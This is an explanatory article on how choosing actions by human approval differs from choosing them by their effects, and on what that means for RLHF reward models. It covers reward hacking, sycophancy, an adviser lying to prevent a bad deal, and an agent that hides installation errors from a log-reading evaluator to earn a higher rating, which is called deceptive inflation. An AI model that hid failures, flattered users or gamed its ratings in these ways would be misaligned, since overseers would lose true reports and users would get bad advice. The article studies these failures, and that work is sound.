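# Choosing actions by human approval or by their real effects: why the two diverge and what this means for reward models

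## Choosing by approval and choosing by effects

An AI system that could take several actions needs a rule for choosing one. Approval-based selection uses the rating a person would give each action, or a prediction of that rating. Effect-based selection uses what each action would cause. Both rules usually lead to the same choice when the person sees and understands what an action does. They lead to different choices when the person is mistaken about the facts, cannot see the consequences, or likes being agreed with.

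The difference matters in practice because much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem it addresses. Unlike games, tasks such as answering emails or running a business don't come with a score, so a machine can learn their objective only through the intentions of the person it works for.

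### Three selection rules

The evaluator is the person who judges an action, or sometimes a model that stands in for that person. P(a) is the predicted approval of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V is the value of what happens afterwards.

- Highest approval: take the action with the largest P(a).
- Approval threshold: fix a pass mark t and take any action with P(a) ≥ t.
- Effects: take the action with the largest E[V | do(a)], the expected value of V if the system carries out a.

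The effect rule uses do(a), a notation from the study of causation, because the rule depends on what a warning changes rather than on how warned people tend to fare. Advisers mostly warn people who are about to make bad deals, so records might well show that people who received warnings lost more money than people who did not. A system that chose actions based on those records would stop warning anyone.

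"Causally accurate action selection" and "effect-based selection" both describe this third rule, though the first is not the name of an established method. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of approval-based selection, called the approval-directed agent, as a safer alternative to a machine with goals of its own.

Suppose a business owner wants to sign a contract that would lose her $100,000, and she asks an AI adviser about it. Without advice, there is an even chance that she signs, so her expected loss is $50,000. The effect of any advice is the amount by which it reduces that loss. A warning cuts the chance of signing to one in ten and the expected loss to $10,000, so its effect is +40, in thousands of dollars. The other figures are calculated the same way.

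| Advice | Predicted approval | Chance that she signs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her | 0.60 | 10% | +40 |
| Endorse signing | 0.85 | 80% | −30 |
| List points on both sides | 0.70 | 40% | +10 |

She likes the contract, so endorsement gets the highest rating. An adviser following the highest-approval rule therefore endorses it, while one following the effect rule warns her. A threshold of 0.65 excludes the warning and allows the other two answers. If the adviser chooses between those two by coin toss, the average effect is −10, which is better than always endorsing but still leaves her worse off than if she had no adviser.

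The highest-approval rule would get this case right as long as her ratings put the warning on top, even if they were wrong about how much each answer is worth. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, build a general definition on the same idea. They write r\*(x, y) for what developers really want from an answer y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy score that training uses instead. The proxy is misspecified whenever it does not preserve r\*'s ranking of the answers. They call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap, though its absolute size can mislead, because subtracting ten from every proxy score increases the gap by ten everywhere without changing any choice.

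For some requests, choosing by approval and choosing by effects lead to nearly the same choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. With the poem, most of the effect anyone wants is for the reader to like it.

A good action can also look wrong to every available judge. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in a 2016 game of Go. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A program that chose its moves by predicted expert approval would presumably have rejected it. The rules of Go determine who has won, but an adviser's estimates about a contract can rarely be checked so clearly. The effect rule also requires someone to specify what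 V counts, and for whom. Leike and colleagues leave the question of whose preferences an agent should follow outside the scope of their proposal. In the contract example, V is the owner's money, which is a convenient measure but an incomplete one, as the next case shows.

### Predicting, choosing and reporting

Predicting effects accurately, choosing by effects, and reporting honestly are different things, though they are easily confused. An adviser that endorses the contract may have forecast the loss perfectly, but still endorse it because its rule ranks answers by rating, without using the forecast.

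Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a similar gap in a language model. They distinguish an agent's belief about its situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns both into an action. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They illustrate the gap with three wall collisions in which the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but chose that direction anyway. These three examples don't show how common the gap is, and the model gave its reports in separate queries, not during the run that produced the move.

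Okcu and colleagues' broader measure, the belief-action gap, is the expected value of the best action under the model's estimated belief minus the expected value of the action it took. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes that read the model's position from its internal activations became less precise, identifying the exact cell in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. So the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs had not become more precise. The exact gap sizes may not be reliable, because the researchers had to infer the model's values from its own choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of held-out actions after reasoning, with four directions to choose from.

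Choosing by effects does not guarantee honesty either. Suppose the adviser has a fourth option, to tell the owner falsely that the other company is about to go bankrupt, and this cuts the chance of signing to 5%. The effect is then +45, so the effect rule picks the lie over the honest warning. An adviser that earned a commission on signed contracts would have reason to lie to encourage signing, and could use an equally accurate causal model to do it. A designer can make V count deception as a harm, but then the honesty comes from V, not from the accuracy of the predictions.

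Truthfulness and honesty also differ. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines them for an agent that answers y to a question about some variable Y. The definitions use two causal models, one for the true structure of the environment and one for the agent's own picture of it.

- The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y.
- The answer is honest if y is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, given what it observes. In symbols, Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ, where Pr_A is the probability under the agent's own model.

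Their example is a football referee who must rule on an offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, he repeats their call, which makes his call honest but not truthful. A second referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report and honestly makes a false call. The first referee was wrong because he lacked information, while the second had all the information he needed but misjudged its source.

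In the contract case, an adviser is dishonest if it says the deal will make a profit but believes it will lose money. If the adviser expects a profit, the same words are honest but untruthful. The list of points on both sides does not clearly fit the definition, because it gives no value for Y. The definition also treats confidence coarsely, so an agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 is honest when it flatly asserts that the sun is shining. Friedl and colleagues chose this form because language models mostly make plain assertions and seldom report probabilities.

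One can prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has the information to settle the question. One can also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests a similar distinction in existing models. It gives a model a factual question under neutral conditions, treats a consistent answer as the model's belief, and then pressures the model to say something else. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches the facts, and honesty measures whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the same comparison to a range of models and found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. At similar sizes, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct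 scored higher than Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct on accuracy (64.38% to 50.12%) but lower on honesty (56.18% to 60.09%). The pattern across sizes is more useful than this comparison, because both models are small by current standards and their honesty scores differ by only about four points.

### How ratings become training

RLHF begins with a language model that already follows instructions. People compare two answers to each of many prompts and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their marks. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for each answer.

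The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in full, uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each answer i has a score r_i, and the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of one half. If judges prefer the endorsement to the warning in 80 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training fits the scores by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the comparisons.

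The reward model is also not trained on what happened after anyone acted on an answer. If the people making the comparisons share the owner's mistake about the contract, the best-fitting reward model scores the endorsement higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make it predict their mistake more reliably.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective as

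maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference copy, typically the model as it stood before this step. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the two models' distributions of answers move apart, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. With a small β, the reward model's score counts for more, so the selection pressure is stronger. Training shifts the model towards answers that rate well, so the finished assistant tends to give them without looking up a predicted rating each time.

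The case for working this way depends on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. People who could not write a good program may still be able to tell that one works. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail when there are few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. The owner's question of whether to sign is close to that exception, because judging a bare "yes" takes the same knowledge of the contract as giving the answer.

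RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks to score work in areas such as mathematics and code. Passing a test is closer to a real effect than getting a good human rating, but Wang and colleagues note that checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

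A reward model can also guide a system's choice of answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. This applies the highest-approval rule to a sample of answers, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high score.

Suppose a single draw from the adviser's model warns the owner 60% of the time, lists both sides 30% of the time and endorses 10% of the time, with an average effect of +24. Best-of-N returns an endorsement whenever at least one of the N draws is an endorsement. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^N, or about 34% for four draws and 81% for sixteen. The average effect falls to roughly zero at four draws and to about −23 at sixteen, although the model has not changed.

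The problem there is the scores, and the same procedure helps when the scores are better. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a test on simulated robot tasks that chose among N noisy copies of one learned action. A single noisy copy earned an average return of 755 at opening a drawer and 878 at sliding a plate. Selection with a perfect scorer raised these returns to 898 and 1,111 for every N. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, selecting from sixteen or more candidates did worse than using a single copy, with returns of 530 and 375. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single copy at every N.

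## How an evaluator's limited view separates approval from effects

An evaluator's mistakes lead to a wrong choice only when they favour the worse action by enough. Suppose she wants good results and rates each action by the value she believes it has. Her rating of an action a is then

approval(a) = V(a) + g(a),

where V(a) is the real value of the action and g(a) is the approval gap, the amount by which she overestimates it. The gap is negative for an action that she underrates. Ratings here are in the same units as V, not on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not affect which action ranks highest.

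Let w be an accurate action, such as the warning about the contract, and e a pleasing one, such as the endorsement. The pleasing action gets the higher rating when V(e) + g(e) > V(w) + g(w). Rearranged, the condition is

g(e) − g(w) > V(w) − V(e).

So the pleasing action wins when its advantage in approval gap exceeds the accurate action's advantage in real value.

In the contract example, the warning is really worth +40 and the endorsement −30, in thousands of dollars, so the evaluator will prefer the endorsement only if its approval gap exceeds the warning's by more than 70. Suppose she believes the contract would earn 50, when it would really lose 100. An endorsement raises the chance of signing from 50% to 80%, so she values it at +15. A warning cuts the chance to 10%, so she values it at −20. Subtracting the real values from hers gives gaps of +45 for the endorsement and −60 for the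 warning. The difference is 105, which is more than 70, so she prefers the endorsement.

A large mistake can also be harmless. If she believes that the contract would lose 20, she is still wrong by 80, but she now values the warning at +8 and the endorsement at −6. The difference between the gaps is 56, which is less than 70, so she still prefers the warning. This evaluator is only mistaken, but many real people also like being agreed with, and this can lead them to rate a pleasing answer higher even when they know the facts.

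### Two causal paths to a high rating

An action can raise its rating by improving the outcome that the evaluator sees, or by changing what she sees or believes. The two causal paths are:

- action → outcome → what she sees and believes → rating
- action → what she sees and believes → rating

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants done, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. It defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. When the observed reward is a person's rating, a better outcome and the person's mistaken belief that the outcome is better both meet this definition. The rating is a single number with no record of how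 the agent obtained it, so training strengthens whichever behaviour produced it.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing the intended task. Their examples include a summary that sounds credible but leaves out key points, and a content recommender that gets more "likes" by making its users more emotional. A person has to observe the system's behaviour before she can rate it, so she is on the causal path from behaviour to feedback, and the system can get better feedback by influencing her. Ward and colleagues argue that this holds even when the interaction has only one step. It also holds when a second AI system advises her on what feedback to give. The adviser may make her harder to fool, but she is still on the path, and the first system now gains from fooling the adviser too.

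As Everitt and colleagues point out, a causal diagram can rule out such an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. The diagram would look the same for an evaluator whose ratings never responded to presentation as for one who was easily impressed. How much a system gains by misleading people therefore depends on who they are and what they can check.

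Changing someone's beliefs is dangerous when it raises the rating without improving the outcome, but it is not harmful in itself. A warning about the contract saves the owner money by changing what she believes and therefore whether she signs.

A system can also change what the evaluator wants. *REALab* (2020) describes a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. Her preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so her ratings rise. Those ratings may be accurate by her new preferences, and the approval gap appears only if V measures the outcome by her original preferences.

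### What RLHF learns from an evaluator who sees only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model how an agent's behavior affects approval through the evaluator's beliefs. The agent moves through a sequence of states, s, and the rewards of those states add up to the sequence's return, G(s). The agent sees every state, but the evaluator sees only a record of the sequence, O(s), such as a log file. Different sequences can leave the same record, so she forms a belief, B, that assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced it. She then compares two records by the return she expects from each. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so she is more likely to pick the record with the lower expected return when the two expected returns are close.

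The learning system wrongly assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given state always produces the same observation, it learns to score each sequence by

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

apart from a constant that affects no choice. The sum runs over the sequences s′ that she considers possible, so G_obs(s) is how good the sequence looks to her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which develops a repair based on modelling what the evaluator believes, also concludes that classical RLHF infers this function.

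A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. Its true value J is the average of G over the sequences it produces, and its rated value J_obs is the average of G_obs. RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues divide the difference between the two values into an overestimation error E⁺, for sequences that look better than they are, and an underestimation error E⁻, for sequences that look worse. Neither can be negative, and on average over the sequences that a policy π produces,

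J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The left side is the approval gap of the whole policy. A policy can raise it by making the evaluator overestimate more or underestimate less. Two kinds of failure follow, both defined by comparison with a reference policy.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It makes results look better than they are, and its rating is higher.
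- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. It corrects or avoids an unfavourable impression at a real cost.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example of each behaviour in the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. As a child, he would be asked by his parents to clean the house when he wanted to go out and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that his parents could see he was working, would be overjustification. They would learn something true, but the cleaning would take longer and he would disturb them while they were trying to watch television. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons explained that an agent can arrive at the behaviour by trial and error, without modelling what the evaluator thinks.

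The main theorem connects these failures to the policies that RLHF selects. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π_best be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. If each state always produces the same observation, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π_best.

The proof is short. π_obs has the higher rated value and the lower true value, so the difference J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs than for π_best. Replacing that difference with E⁺ − E⁻ for each policy gives

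[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π_best)] + [E⁻(π_best) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the evaluator overestimates π_obs by more than π_best, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because she also rates it higher. If she underestimates π_obs by less than π_best, it shows overjustification, because its true value is also lower.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in a form close to the condition for a wrong choice between two actions. A worse policy can appear optimal only if evaluation error favors it by at least as much as it loses in true return.

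The theorem describes what goes wrong when RLHF selects a worse policy, but it does not show how often that happens or how much value is lost. It applies to a system fully trained on unlimited comparisons, and one that stops well short of that might behave differently. It also assumes that the evaluator chooses more consistently than real people do, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They further assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, which excludes an agent that reports on its own work, such as an asset manager that falsely assures its client that her investments are growing.

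Filan questioned using the truly optimal policy as the reference, because the evaluator might happen to learn a great deal from it. An ordinary policy that she learned less from could then count as deceptive. Emmons replied that a more modest policy could be the reference instead, but he believed the theorem would then no longer hold.

The definition of "overjustification" also covers cases in which the agent makes no effort to inform the evaluator. Suppose an excellent action leaves the same record as a disastrous one, so the evaluator rates both poorly, and RLHF selects a merely decent action whose record she cannot mistake for the disaster's. The decent action meets the definition because it is worth less than the excellent one and she underestimates it less.

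Emmons told Filan that the hidden part of the model can also represent facts the evaluator could work out only with more computation than she has, as when a chess program looks further ahead than its opponent. The paper proves nothing specific about this interpretation, but the interpretation fits the business owner, who can read every clause of the contract without seeing that it will lose her money. *RLHS* (2025) notes that the model of Lang and colleagues also differs from cases like hers because it counts value only within the interaction, whereas a user who takes bad advice is harmed by the decision she makes afterwards.

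### Hiding errors and adding logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software from a command line while the evaluator reads the log. In one case, the agent installs Nvidia graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can add the instruction `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, so a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator would prefer to know about it.

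If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. The evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability p_H, so to her the silent log is worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the three options have these values:

| After installing the drivers | True value | Rated value | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
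| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

Hiding errors is worth 0.5 less than logging them, but its approval gap is 1.5 larger, so RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. For these values of p and r, RLHF selects hiding over logging whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), or 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure therefore still rewards hiding, because she values a silent log at −3.8 and a logged failure at −4.

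Greater suspicion gives the right result here, but it does not help when CUDA is unlikely to install. With p = 0.1, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, whereas trying CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5. An evaluator with p_H = 0.9 rates stopping at −4.4 because she takes the absence of CUDA output as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF selects the attempt with errors logged. The agent gives up 3.5 in true value to avoid appearing to hide something, which is called overjustification. If p_H is below 5/6, RLHF selects hiding instead.

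When p is above 0 and below 1/3, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF does not choose it for any value of p_H. Hiding always gets a higher rating than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success looks much better.

In the other case the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation is silent. A verbose option also records successes, but it produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not see. When the log does not mention NumPy, she gives a probability p_D to a quiet success and 1 − p_D to the agent never having tried. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, success is worth 5, failure costs 1, and the verbose log takes 1 off the value of a success. Leaving out the value of Python, which is the same throughout,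 the options compare as follows:

| After installing Python | True value | Rated value if p_D = 0.1 | Rated value if p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Try NumPy with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful evaluator gets verbose logs and loses 0.5. The trusting evaluator gets an agent that never tries to install NumPy and leaves her to assume that it succeeded, and she loses 2. The second result is mainly deceptive inflation, though it also meets the definition of overjustification, because she slightly underestimates the default log and does not underestimate stopping. The selected policy changes at p_D = 0.3, but the default log is not selected at any level of trust, because its successes look the same to the evaluator as stopping and its failures look worse.

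Filan suggested that overjustification is a downside people accept to guard against deception, and Emmons agreed that one can see it that way. In the NumPy example this caution is worthwhile, since verbose logs are a quarter as harmful as misplaced trust. In the CUDA example with p = 0.1, however, caution leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, varying her beliefs and the penalties. With p = 0.5, the selected behaviour changed where the formulas predicted in every CUDA setting and in all but four of the NumPy settings. These runs check the mathematics, but runs with a simulated evaluator cannot measure how suspicious real people are or how often real agents have the chance to hide a failure.

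### When knowing what is hidden helps

An evaluator can give the right ratings on average without seeing everything. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy, understands how the environment works and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She may still misjudge individual sequences, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. With this knowledge, she could calculate the policy's expected return without looking at the record.

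Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because the policy keeps changing. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, if the agent always hides its failures, the correct value of p_H is 1, and ratings based on that belief teach the agent to log its errors. The evaluator then no longer sees silent logs that could confirm her suspicion. If her p_H drifts below 5/6, further training on her ratings teaches the agent to hide its failures again.

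The evaluator also can't always solve the problem by choosing her ratings strategically. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions, a, b and c, in which b and c normally leave the same record. The best action is c, but it occasionally produces the result of a. If the evaluator rates the shared record above the record of a, RLHF selects b, because b produces the shared record every time. If she rates it below, RLHF selects a. No set of ratings makes RLHF prefer c to both alternatives.

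The learning system might instead account for her limited view. Suppose it is given her exact beliefs after seeing each record. It can then infer from her comparisons the return she expects from each record, and must use these expectations to work out the returns of the sequences themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that it can do this up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of all changes in returns that could come from changing the rewards of individual states and that leave all her expectations the same. They write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B turns returns into her expectations and Γ turns the rewards of states into returns.

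In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the agent stopped or that it succeeded quietly, but the system can still determine the value of both outcomes. It can learn the value of stopping from unambiguous logs that involve the same states. If stopping is worth 0, p_D is 0.9 and the evaluator values the silent log at 4.5, then a quiet success must be worth 5.

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's ratings still leave the reward function ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so her ratings depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The system could therefore learn a reward function that favours turning off error messages by any amount and still predicts all her comparisons correctly, as long as it lowers the reward for success with messages on enough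 to keep that average the same.

Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that was given the simulated evaluator's beliefs, using four settings in which ordinary RLHF did not choose the best policy. The new version found the best policy in three of them. It failed in the CUDA example with p and p_H both at 0.5, where its policy still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes, a CUDA case with p = 0.1, to luck because ambiguity remained there too, so the theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes.

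Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns when there is no ambiguity. If ambiguity remains, some reward functions that fit every rating lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. The beliefs are also hard to describe in practice, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the full state of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

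## How a reward model comes to favour agreement over accuracy

RLHF can teach an assistant to agree too often when evaluators share a user's mistake or like being agreed with, even if they can see everything that matters. The result is sycophancy, or endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it conflicts with fact or sound judgement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this process mathematically from people's comparisons of answers to the trained assistant. In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says he thinks so but isn't sure. Muscle can't turn into fat, so the assistant should correct him. How people compare answers that correct him with answers that agree determines which kind training pushes the assistant towards.

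### From comparisons to a reward gap

Suppose a model can answer this user with a friendly or a blunt "yes", or with a friendly or a blunt "no". People compare each "yes" with each "no", and prefer the "yes" this often:

| | Against the friendly "no" | Against the blunt "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly "yes" | 55% | 83% |
| Blunt "yes" | 31% | 65% |

If people prefer one answer to another with probability P, the difference between the two scores under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of P. The four percentages in the table correspond to differences of 0.2, 1.6, −0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.4.

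Shapira and colleagues call this average the mixed-pair bias statistic. For a prompt x,

B(x) = average of ln[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)],

where y₁ is an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one, both drawn from the model as it was before RLHF. The mean reward gap, Δ(x), is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting answers. Scores of 1.0 and 0 for the two agreeing answers, and 0.8 and −0.6 for the two correcting answers, fit the table. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so Δ is also 0.4.

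The two numbers match because each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and averaging these differences gives the difference between the average scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that B and Δ are equal whenever some set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons.

B can be negative even if people prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the rest include an absurd explanation and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of 60% are +0.41 and those of 1% are −4.60, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores correction higher on average, because a few strong preferences for correction outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

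Shapira and colleagues show how to build such an example for any win rate below 100%, but the preferences it requires quickly become implausible as the win rate rises. For agreement to win 90% of comparisons and still have a negative gap, some agreeing answers would have to lose by odds of about 10¹⁹ to one. The exception therefore matters mainly when the majority for agreement is narrow.

Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce are a more realistic problem. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. People usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so their preferences go in a circle. B is about +0.32, but the best-fitting scores give a Δ of about −0.07. In general,

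Δ(x) ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often agreement beats correction, and both the real and the predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 5% and 95%, an average error of two percentage points allows Δ to fall 0.42 below B. That would be enough to cancel the gap in the muscle example.

### What training does with the gap

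Let k = 1/β, where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that a larger k means stronger selection pressure. If training reaches the best possible policy, the new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(k·r), where r is its score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For any quantity g that one can measure in an answer, the average then changes by

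Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / E[e^(k·r)],

with the covariance and the expectation both taken over the original model's answers. Whatever tends to occur in high-scoring answers becomes more common.

To apply this to agreement, let g be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. If p is the original probability of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) for agreeing and correcting answers, the probability of agreement changes by

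p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(k·r)].

Suppose the original model agrees with the user about muscle 20% of the time, and uses the friendly and blunt versions of each answer equally often. With the scores above, training raises agreement to 25% at k = 1, 32% at k = 3 and 65% at k = 10. If the model never agreed with a false belief, training could not increase its agreement, because the factor p(1 − p) would be zero.

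When k is small, training increases whichever kind of answer has the higher mean reward. When k is large, the highest scores matter more than the averages, and the direction can reverse. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten correcting answers score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so training at k = 0.5 raises their share from 20% to 23%. At k = 2, the rare corrections that score 3 outweigh this difference in averages, and the share of agreeing answers falls to 4%. A rare and very persuasive agreeing answer could have the opposite effect, so that light training reduces agreement while heavier training increases it.

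Best-of-N selection has a similar formula. Let U be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selecting the best of N draws changes the average of g by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Selection depends only on how the answers rank. In the muscle example, the friendly "yes" ranks first and makes up 10% of draws, so agreement rises from 20% to 38% with four draws and 81% with sixteen. If the blunt "yes" scored −2 instead of 0, the mean reward gap would be −0.6, but sixteen draws would still produce agreement 81% of the time. A negative mean gap therefore does not rule out sycophancy when selection is strong.

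### Scores from public reward models

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. In others, he says he doesn't think the assistant's answer is right and asks whether the assistant is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

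Correction had a higher average score than agreement on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. This was partly expected, because they had used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers. But the average could have been a poor guide to the top-scoring answers, as in the example with the blunt "yes". Here it correctly predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, even with another model's answers. That second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement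 learning than before it.

The figure of 30 to 40% is less certain than the direction of the change. The instructions for the agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may come from higher scores for a confident style. Some prompts contained no false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. Developers of commercial assistants often use much larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

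### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to stop RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing as little else as possible. They prove that, of all the models that agree with a false belief no more often than the original model did, exactly one is closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. Training produces this model by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief.

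The value of λ follows from the formula for training. Subtracting λ from a score multiplies that answer's weight by e^(−kλ), so the probability of agreement after training is

p · e^(−kλ) · m₁ / [p · e^(−kλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

This equals the original p when e^(−kλ) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/k) · ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, because training does not then increase agreement.

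In the muscle example, a penalty of λ = 0.29 keeps agreement at 20% when k = 1. Training still makes the friendly version of each answer, "yes" or "no", more likely relative to the blunt version, so it keeps what the reward model has learned about tone. At k = 10, the penalty that keeps agreement at 20% is 0.20, so developers who changed the selection pressure would have to recalculate it. They would need a larger penalty to bring agreement below 20%.

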